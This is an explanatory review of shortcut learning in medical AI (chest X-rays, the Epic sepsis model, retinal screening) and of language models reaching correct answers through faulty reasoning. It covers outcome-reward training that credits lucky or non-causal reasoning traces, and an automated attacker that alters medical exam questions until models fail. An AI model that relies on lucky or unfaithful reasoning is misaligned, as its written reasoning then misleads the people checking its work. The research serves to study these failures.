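| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on equal rates had the lowest score on the familiar test and the highest in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar X-rays was still statistically significant in all four sets with unequal rates.

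Developing a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

In a more extreme case, several teams reported that their networks could accurately detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that these teams had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different places. The positive ones often came from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones from the NIH's archive. Any difference between the two sources therefore separated the ill from the healthy perfectly.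 When DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way and tested them on X-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

They altered X-rays to find out what the models relied on. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image made the models more likely to predict COVID-19, apparently because patients in the two sources were positioned differently. The researchers also checked whether the gap arose because X-rays published in papers show more obvious disease. They counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

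A good score at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts. The difference in positioning was also present in the Spanish data, so the models may have relied on it for some of the performance they kept there. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. A model that learned to detect the drain would score well at any hospital that uses drains, but would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

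Later work has found subtler shortcuts and a partial remedy. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness can serve as shortcuts. These depend on the equipment and its settings, and cropping the image can't remove them. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that annotating X-rays in more detail, rather than giving each a single label, reduced shortcut learning and improved diagnosis, especially on data from elsewhere.

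These studies all examined research models. They show that shortcuts arise easily when disease rates differ between data sources, but not how often shortcuts have harmed patients.

### A sepsis alert that learned from doctors' decisions

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Among the patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

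In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

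Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. Under Epic's definition, the sepsis begins at noon. A model whose score rises as the doctor becomes worried will look accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. If the doctor misses the sepsis altogether, the training data give the model no signal to learn from at the time a warning would have helped. The Michigan team removed scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, which made the test harder and more useful.

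The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. This resembles a shortcut, because an antibiotic order reflects what the doctor already thinks and would be missing in the cases where the doctor needs help. Unlike in the X-ray models, the definition of the right answer was also flawed, so a model that matched Epic's labels perfectly would still have been of limited use.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. That fairly describes part of the gap, but a hospital that wants early warnings needs to know how well the model performs before treatment starts.

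Results elsewhere suggest that the mix of patients mattered too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, which covered nine hospitals, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing, at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis. It was 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% had it. The hospitals in between showed no clear trend. Hospitals with more sepsis may also treat more complicated patients, in whom sepsis is harder to distinguish from other serious illness. A higher rate of sepsis does not lower AUROC by itself.

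The mix can also change suddenly. In the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues followed into the COVID-19 pandemic, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

### The second version and the effect of a rare outcome

Epic released a second version in 2022. It trained the new model on a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, and let each hospital adjust it using local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The first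 version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version still achieved 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

Much of this improvement probably came from fixing the faults that outside researchers had identified. But Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the type of model and the local adjustment at once, so the study can't show how much each change contributed.

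Most of the new version's alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. By the usual measures, the model was more accurate at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it raised no alert for 96% of patients without sepsis, than at Oregon Health & Science University, where the figure was 88%. But only 20% of flagged patients at MetroHealth had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because 1.8% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis and 6.4% of Oregon's did. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model had been just as accurate there, about half of the flagged patients would have had it.

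The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 out of 100 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more alerts than it expected. Hospitals can correct this by using local tests to set their own thresholds, without changing the model.

Two features of the study may make the new version look somewhat better than it is. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. They also counted a case as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which left out cases that nobody recognized or treated. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations were still using the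 first.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who checks them for diabetic retinopathy. This takes up to ten weeks. Google developed a system to give an answer in under ten minutes.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reported an earlier test of an algorithm of this kind on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The algorithm caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders caught 74%. It cleared 96% of the remaining images, compared with 98% for the graders. But the test included only images that were good enough to grade.

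Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's system. The clinics often could not produce images of the quality the system required. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said that a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

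The model rejected poor images by design, because rejecting them is safer than risking a wrong answer. But the accuracy score did not account for the consequences of those rejections. If a system is right on 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 20% of all images, only 76 in every 100 get a correct answer on the spot.

A separate trial suggests that the model itself was sound. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues used the system to screen 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, similar to the 93.5% for the specialists who checked the images, and it caught more of the cases (91% against 85%). The trial ended in March 2020, so it does not show that Google had since solved the problem of rejected images.

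Google's algorithm has also held up on a larger scale in India, where clinics have used it to screen more than 600,000 patients. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 of these patients. The algorithm caught 97.0% of cases of severe or worse disease and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so it didn't declare any of them healthy. Several of the researchers work for Google, but the random sample is a strength because it comes from ordinary use rather than from images chosen for a test.

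A system can also accept poor images and misread them. The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed a different retinal system using images that experts took with fixed hospital cameras, after giving patients drops to widen their pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested it on images of 11,199 people in India, taken by field workers with handheld cameras and without the drops. The system caught only 63% of the eyes that needed referral, and just 30% of the eyes it flagged for referral actually needed one.

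Such images can contain enough information for a diagnosis. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a system trained on handheld images that caught 94% of referable cases. The test images came from the same project as the training data, so the score does not show how the system would perform if conditions changed. Still, the contrast suggests that the first system failed largely because it had been trained on a different kind of image.

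### External validations from 2025 and 2026

The sepsis model is not typical of Epic's products. Patel and colleagues combined outside tests of five Epic models and compared the results with the company's own figures.

| What the Epic model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
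| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Across more than 540,000 patient stays, the deterioration model did as well on average as Epic had reported. But its AUROC in individual groups ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so the average doesn't guarantee similar performance at any one hospital. The large drop for the end-of-life model is harder to interpret because two of its three outside studies included only cancer patients, and telling apart patients who all have a serious illness is harder than picking the seriously ill out of a general population. Those two studies found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the much larger study of older adults found 0.82.

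A drop in AUROC can also matter less than a loss of accuracy in the predicted risks. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, summarizes a test of a model that was trained on Asian datasets to estimate the risk of pregnancy complications. On 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria, its AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865, so it still ranked most patients in the right order. But its average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual risk, rose from about 5 percentage points to 23. Staff who took its risk estimates literally would often have been badly misled.

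The model did worst among women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUROC for them was 0.581, and it wrongly flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. This group had so few records that the AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.73. Models trained on one public dataset scored 0.920 in Nigeria, compared with 0.816 for those trained on another. Simple recalibration and simpler models transferred better than the complex one. The results don't establish whether the cause was a shortcut, a different rate of complications or differences in how the clinics took measurements.

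Some reported failures may be partly due to chance. Yesil's *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test* (2026) describes a model that predicts liver injury in children with one type of pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.829 in the developers' own test and 0.755 among 640 children at a second hospital in Nanjing. Across the whole study, 4.2% of children had liver injury. At that rate, the second hospital would have had about 27 cases, too few to measure a difference of this size reliably.

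A model for delirium, a sudden confusion common among older hospital patients, transferred much better. Yesil reports in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (2026) that developers trained it at Mount Sinai Hospital, partly on clinicians' written notes, and then ran it live at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second, although the patients differed in age, ethnicity and reasons for admission. The two hospitals belong to the same health system, which may have made the transfer easier.

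After the model went live at Morningside, staff detected delirium in 19.6% of patients a month, up from 9.2%. About three in four of the patients the model flagged did not have delirium, so staff had to check many false alarms. The study did not show that patients went home sooner or had fewer complications.

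## How often do current language models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, and does training cause it?

Unlike the chest X-ray models, language models usually write a reasoning trace, so a specialist can check whether a correct answer rests on a mistake. The rate varies with the model, the task and what the specialist counts as a mistake. In a detailed study of leading models on hard physics questions, about one correct answer in six had a reasoning fault somewhere in the trace, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of 154.

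### Faults behind correct physics answers

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested three leading models at the time, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. They chose only questions that had one exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. The models answered in numbered steps, which produced 237 solutions. To prepare for testing whether other models could spot the errors, the researchers recorded whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to state something false.

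The researchers found 130 solutions with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and at least one error. Those 24 make up 16% of the 154 correct answers. The rule counted any false statement as an error, even one the model later corrected or never used, so the researchers also sorted the 24 by how the error affected the solution.

| Where the error was | Solutions | Example |
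|---|---|---|
| In exploratory work, or corrected before the conclusion | 8 | The model states a wrong value for a property of a quantum channel, then calculates the right one a few steps later |
| In a side claim | 7 | The model misdescribes the phase of a wave, but the question asked only for its amplitude |
| In the calculation, with no effect on the result | 7 | The same wrong factor, either 1 or −1, enters twice and cancels out |
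| In the argument for the answer | 2 | See below |

One of the two failed arguments concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question was whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The answer was still correct, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency.

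The other question asked how many values in a particular set lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that the values above zero come in identical pairs. The two values that mattered are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the model still counted correctly. If the limit had been 11.8, only one would have been below it, and treating the two as identical would have led to a wrong count.

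The 16% matters to someone who plans to reuse the working, such as an engineer who copies an intermediate value out of a solution, because that value could be false even if the final answer is right. It is the wrong figure for judging whether the test score overstates what the models can work out, because it counts mistakes they had already corrected. Removing the two solutions whose arguments failed lowers the models' accuracy from 65.0% to 64.1%, while removing all 24 flawed solutions would lower it to 54.9%. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that leading models get one correct answer in six by luck.

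However, with only two cases in a sample of this size, the true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The labels are also open to dispute. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated every solution. One of those models, GPT-5.5, had written a third of the solutions. Where both methods covered a solution, the physicists' labels matched the debate's on whether it contained an error 79% of the time. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24.

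The rule may also have missed some lucky answers, because it did not count a missing derivation as an error if everything the model wrote was true. If a model recalled the answer and added only true statements, its reasoning would be counted as sound.

### Why weaker models are lucky more often

Suppose a model guesses correctly on one in ten of the questions it can't work out. If it can work out 80 questions in 100, it gets another 2 right by luck, so about 2% of its correct answers are lucky. If it can work out only 20, it gets another 8 right by luck, and the share rises to about 29%. We should therefore expect lucky answers to make up a larger share of weaker models' correct answers, even if those models are no better at guessing.

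Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, found a large difference of this kind using puzzles about the word "not". Here is a small one:

- A is true if B is true.
- B is true if C is not true.
- C is true if D is not true.
- D is true if B is not true.

If B is true, then D is false, so C is true, so B is false. If B is false, the same chain makes it true. No assignment of true and false satisfies the rules.

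Whether A holds then depends on the convention the researchers stated in the prompt. Under the "skeptical" convention, a statement holds if it is true in every consistent assignment. No consistent assignments exist here, so A holds automatically. Under the "credulous" convention, a statement holds if it is true in at least one consistent assignment, so A doesn't hold. A model that overlooks the loop and follows the rules forward will conclude that A is true, which is the correct answer under the skeptical convention.

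The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles with loops like this one, under both conventions. They also searched the skeptical traces for the reason the answer is correct, which is that no consistent assignment exists.

| Model | Correct under the skeptical convention | Of these, trace gives the reason | Correct under the credulous convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 |
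| o4-mini | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama3-8B | 25 | 0 | 2 |

The search looked for particular phrasings, so it could have missed a reason that a model worded differently. The last column avoids this problem because it depends only on answers. Llama3-8B went from 25 correct answers to 2 on the same 30 puzzles when the convention changed. It would have ranked well above DeepSeek-R1 on a test that used only the skeptical convention, even though DeepSeek-R1 usually gave the right reason for its correct answers and Llama3-8B never did.

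Bao and colleagues also compared traces with certified solutions across the whole benchmark. Only about a third to a half of each model's correct answers had a trace that stated something checkable. Among these, none of the 724 traces from the three stronger models contradicted the certified solution, compared with 14% for Qwen2.5-coder, 23% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39% for Llama3-8B. The puzzles were artificial and all of similar size, and two of the stronger models solved every one, so the stronger models' traces may still contain contradictions on harder problems.

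Faulty reasoning is more common in a task that the strongest models find hard. In *SEABED*, Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about recorded speech in Indonesian, Thai and Malay, such as which emotion a speaker's voice conveys, and audited 543 answers from each of three models. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right 49% of the time, and 8.7% of its correct answers came with reasoning that contradicted the recording or wasn't supported by it. GPT-Audio 1.5 was right 31% of the time, and 15.0% of its correct answers had such reasoning. For MERaLiON-3-10B, a regional model, the figures were 29% and 26.1%.

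Half of the questions were multiple choice, so guesses sometimes succeeded, but guessing can't easily explain why MERaLiON's rate was so much higher than GPT-Audio's when their accuracy was nearly the same. The rates are rough because another language model assigned the labels and the researchers checked only a small sample. A model may also have picked up the right cue in the recording and described it badly.

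Some published rates are much higher because of how researchers chose the questions. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) picked 32 maths questions that a small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only ever through faulty reasoning. On these questions, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. This shows that the leading models of 2025 could also be right for bad reasons on such questions, but not how often they were on ordinary ones.

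To measure how often models reach correct medical answers through faulty reasoning, doctors would have to grade the reasoning behind correct answers. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026), two doctors and a final-year medical student reviewed explanations from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only for questions the models got wrong. Several explanations contained accurate medical facts but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Correct answers could have the same flaw in their reasoning, but a review of only wrong answers can't detect it.

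### How an outcome reward credits luck

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training procedure makes high-reward attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to the same question, and the procedure scores each one relative to the others:

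advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A solution with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions. Four are sound and reach the right answer. The other six contain faults, but two of them reach the right answer by luck. The six solutions with right answers each get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0, so the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

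- Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = +0.82, whether it is sound or lucky.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.6) / 0.49 = −1.22.
- The six faulty solutions have an average advantage of (2 × 0.82 − 4 × 1.22) / 6 = −0.54.

Training therefore reinforces the two lucky solutions just as strongly as the sound ones. But faulty reasoning becomes less likely overall, because it usually leads to a wrong answer.

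In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If sound reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to reach the right answer, and the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers, then sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average and faulty reasoning a negative one. Sound reasoning was more likely to reach the right answer in the physics data, where all 130 solutions without an error were right, compared with 24 of the 107 with one (22%). The perfect score among error-free solutions is almost guaranteed, because a wrong final answer is itself an error.

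The proof is about averages, so training could still reinforce a faulty method that usually works. If both lucky solutions relied on the same trick, such as recalling a memorised answer, training would strengthen that trick while weakening the other faulty solutions. If all ten solutions had been right, each reward would have equalled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the question, however many were lucky. Wen and colleagues themselves warn that training can reinforce a false belief that happens to give right answers.

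Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the ones they used. If such errors were left in a training set, a faulty solution that matched the wrong reference answer would get full credit, while a sound solution would get none.

### What training on answers does to reasoning

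Researchers had noticed that a base model, meaning one that hasn't yet had this training, often catches up with the trained version if both get enough attempts at each question. Some concluded that training only makes a model find solutions faster that it could already produce. Wen and colleagues objected that with hundreds of attempts, a base model will reach many right answers by luck. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its chain of thought is also correct. For G sampled solutions, of which C have the right answer and D have both the right answer and correct reasoning, the two measures are

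Pass@K = 1 − (G−C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−D choose K) / (G choose K)

where "n choose K" is the number of ways to pick K items from n. In the example above, G is 10, C is 6 and D is 4. With two attempts, Pass@2 is 87% and CoT-Pass@2 is 67%.

They compared the open model Qwen2.5-32B before and after outcome training. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 edition came out after the base model's training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the lead on that edition. The benefit was less apparent on two easier sets of maths problems. It did not carry over to Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

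A smaller language model checked each solution several times to judge whether the reasoning was correct, and the researchers confirmed some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand. The reasoning also had to be complete to pass, so part of the gain may come from a habit of writing out more steps.

When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right, so there were few wrong answers left for the reward to penalise, but many answers still had flawed reasoning.

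Mang and colleagues trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward and another with a rubric reward, for which a second model scored the whole solution from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that question. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model trained with the outcome reward produced at least one solution with both a right answer and valid reasoning on 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained with the rubric reward.

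The faults in the outcome-trained model were mostly more serious than those in the physics study. Of the 131 faults that the researchers classified, only 15 were errors with no effect on the answer. In 34 cases, the model applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. In 21, it wrote what the researchers call a miracle step, a jump to the correct result after confused or invalid working. The difference between the studies is partly due to a stricter standard, because Mang and colleagues counted gaps in justification that Yeadon and colleagues would not have counted.

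Many miracle steps may be recalled answers. The researchers made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model had written a miracle step, and for 63% of those where its reasoning had failed in some other way. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The researchers treat this as a correlation, since a model could also narrow down the candidates using cues in the question.

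The rubric reward cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote longer derivations with more room for small slips. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the rubrics, graded the examples used to train the scoring model and judged the final solutions. That could have favoured the rubric-trained model, although a comparison with human judgements found no such bias.

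A trace can also become less relevant to the answer during training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small open models on 40 tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. They measured causal importance by cutting the trace short at successive points and making the model answer early. If the model's answer was already as likely as it was with the full trace, the rest of the trace had made no difference. They measured sufficiency by removing the answer from the trace and asking another model to work out the answer, once with the question and once without it. They counted the trace as sufficient if the two answers matched.

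In the main experiment, training improved a 3-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures were low after the original training, the model did about as well without reasoning as with it, so the traces had contributed little. Where either measure was high, training with reasoning produced accuracy about 18 points higher than training without it.

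These three studies differ in what they compare and what they measure.

| Study | Comparison | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Before and after outcome training | Soundness of the trace | Better on AIME, no better on Minerva |
| Mang and colleagues | Outcome reward and rubric reward | Soundness of the trace | Far more lucky answers with the outcome reward |
| Yu and colleagues | Before and after outcome training | Whether the answer depends on the trace, and whether the trace is enough to find it | Each fell on nearly half of the tasks |

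The results are compatible, because training on answers can make written reasoning sounder on average and still leave many correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning, which a better reward would have removed. It can also teach a model to solve some tasks without using its written reasoning, in which case even flawless written reasoning is weak evidence of how the model would handle a different population of cases. Mang and colleagues did not compare their model's reasoning before and after training, so their result can't show that training on answers created the faults. None of the three studies involved training a leading commercial model.

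Yu and colleagues found that the loss was avoidable. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, they trained the model on a stronger model's reasoning traces, without the answers, before outcome training. With 512 of these examples per task, sufficiency rose to about 0.75 by the end of outcome training, compared with less than 0.1 without them. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the traces without reducing accuracy.

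### Rewarding the steps instead

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution. Its best-known early test is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled 800,000 steps in model-written maths solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores solutions, and used it to choose the best of many attempts at each problem. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the chosen answers were right 72.9% of the time. Answers chosen by a reward model trained only on final answers were right 63.8% of the time, and the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

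The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the feedback differed. Step labels gave better results than final-answer checks at every amount of data. Using a strong reward model to judge whether the whole solution was correct also worked better than checking the final answer. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the answer check had marked as good. But they didn't use the feedback to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they measured success by final answers, so the experiment doesn't show that process supervision makes a model reason more soundly.

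Step labels are expensive, but a later theoretical result suggests that they may not be essential for learning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers a learner that sees only the total reward for each attempt, which is the sum of unseen rewards for its steps. If the attempts cover the relevant steps well enough, the learner can estimate the step rewards by finding values that add up to the observed totals. The paper proves that learning from totals then requires no more data than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps.

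Those factors can be large in practice. The error bound grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. Solutions four times as long would therefore need 64 times as many attempts for the same guarantee, if coverage stayed the same. The theorem also concerns how well a learner can maximise the reward it is given. If that reward depends only on right answers, the estimated step rewards will favour steps that lead to right answers, including those that do so by luck.

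Rewarding steps doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with only half a billion parameters on primary-school maths problems. Its accuracy was 63.7% with a process reward and 53.8% with an outcome reward. According to the abstract, the process reward also made the steps more valid, but the results table shows valid traces for only 22% of 45 sampled questions, compared with 40% for the outcome reward. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. With a mix of nine parts process reward to one part outcome reward, 60% of the traces were valid and accuracy was 61.1%. The process reward checked only whether the numbers in each step matched those in a reference solution, so a trace that contradicted itself could still receive much of it.

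## What happens when a familiar question is altered, or has no single right answer?

Because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, researchers also test its reasoning by altering a question and seeing what happens to the answer. When one team did this with medical exam questions in early 2025, four of six language models lost more than 25 points of accuracy. The strongest models of 2026 are much more robust, but even the best fail some easy questions when they have to be right every time. Cases on which experts disagree are harder to test, because scoring against a single answer key can penalize a reasonable answer and reward a guess.

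### What a perturbation test can show

There are three basic kinds of change, and each calls for a different response.

| Change to the question | What the answer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Stay the same | Someone mistypes a few words in a dosing question |
| A detail that matters changes | Change | The child weighs 12 kg instead of 20 kg |
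| A detail that matters disappears | Give way to a question or "I don't know" | The record no longer gives the child's weight |

A system that gives every child 300 mg would pass the first test and fail the other two. Passing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a system would pass the others.

A wrong answer to an altered question suggests that the earlier right answer depended on something the alteration removed, but only if the new question is as clear and as easy as the old one. The model may also have refused to answer or made a chance error. Language models often respond differently when asked the same question again. Suppose a model gets each question right on 90% of tries. If a researcher keeps only the questions it got right the first time and asks them again unchanged, the model will miss 10% of them. If the researcher instead repeats each question up to five times,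 stopping at the first error, the model will miss 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

A drop in accuracy can also understate how many answers have changed. If ten answers go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right, the number of correct answers falls by only six, although fourteen have changed.

### Exam questions without the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those.

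| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text assigns three of the drops to the wrong models.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got 63 of the original questions right, but on the altered questions DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Gemini 40. Of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops, and they were the only two built specifically to reason at length before answering.

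In the original version, a model can compare the options and pick the best one, but in the altered version it has to make the further judgement that none of them is good enough. Bedi and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both, and that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both. If the right answer was to reassure the patient and one of the remaining options is a harmless blood test, a model might understand the case and still choose the blood test as the closest to correct. No doctors took the altered questions, so we can't tell from the study how much harder the change makes them for people. The study does show that the older models relied heavily on having the right answer listed among the options, as it wouldn't be with a real patient.

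### An attacker that keeps trying

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger failure rate in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. They first made a mild change to MedQA, telling 16 models that more than one option could be correct. The median score fell from 86% to 80%. Four models stayed above 90%, while three lost more than 35%.

The researchers then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and used an automated attacker to alter them. It could change a question in six ways, including adding wrong options, inverting the question, surrounding the case with a distracting story and inserting something physiologically impossible. It based each further change on the model's previous answer, and stopped when the model answered incorrectly or after five rounds. By the end, the median model had answered 94% of the questions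 incorrectly. The most resistant model, o4-mini, had answered 69% incorrectly.

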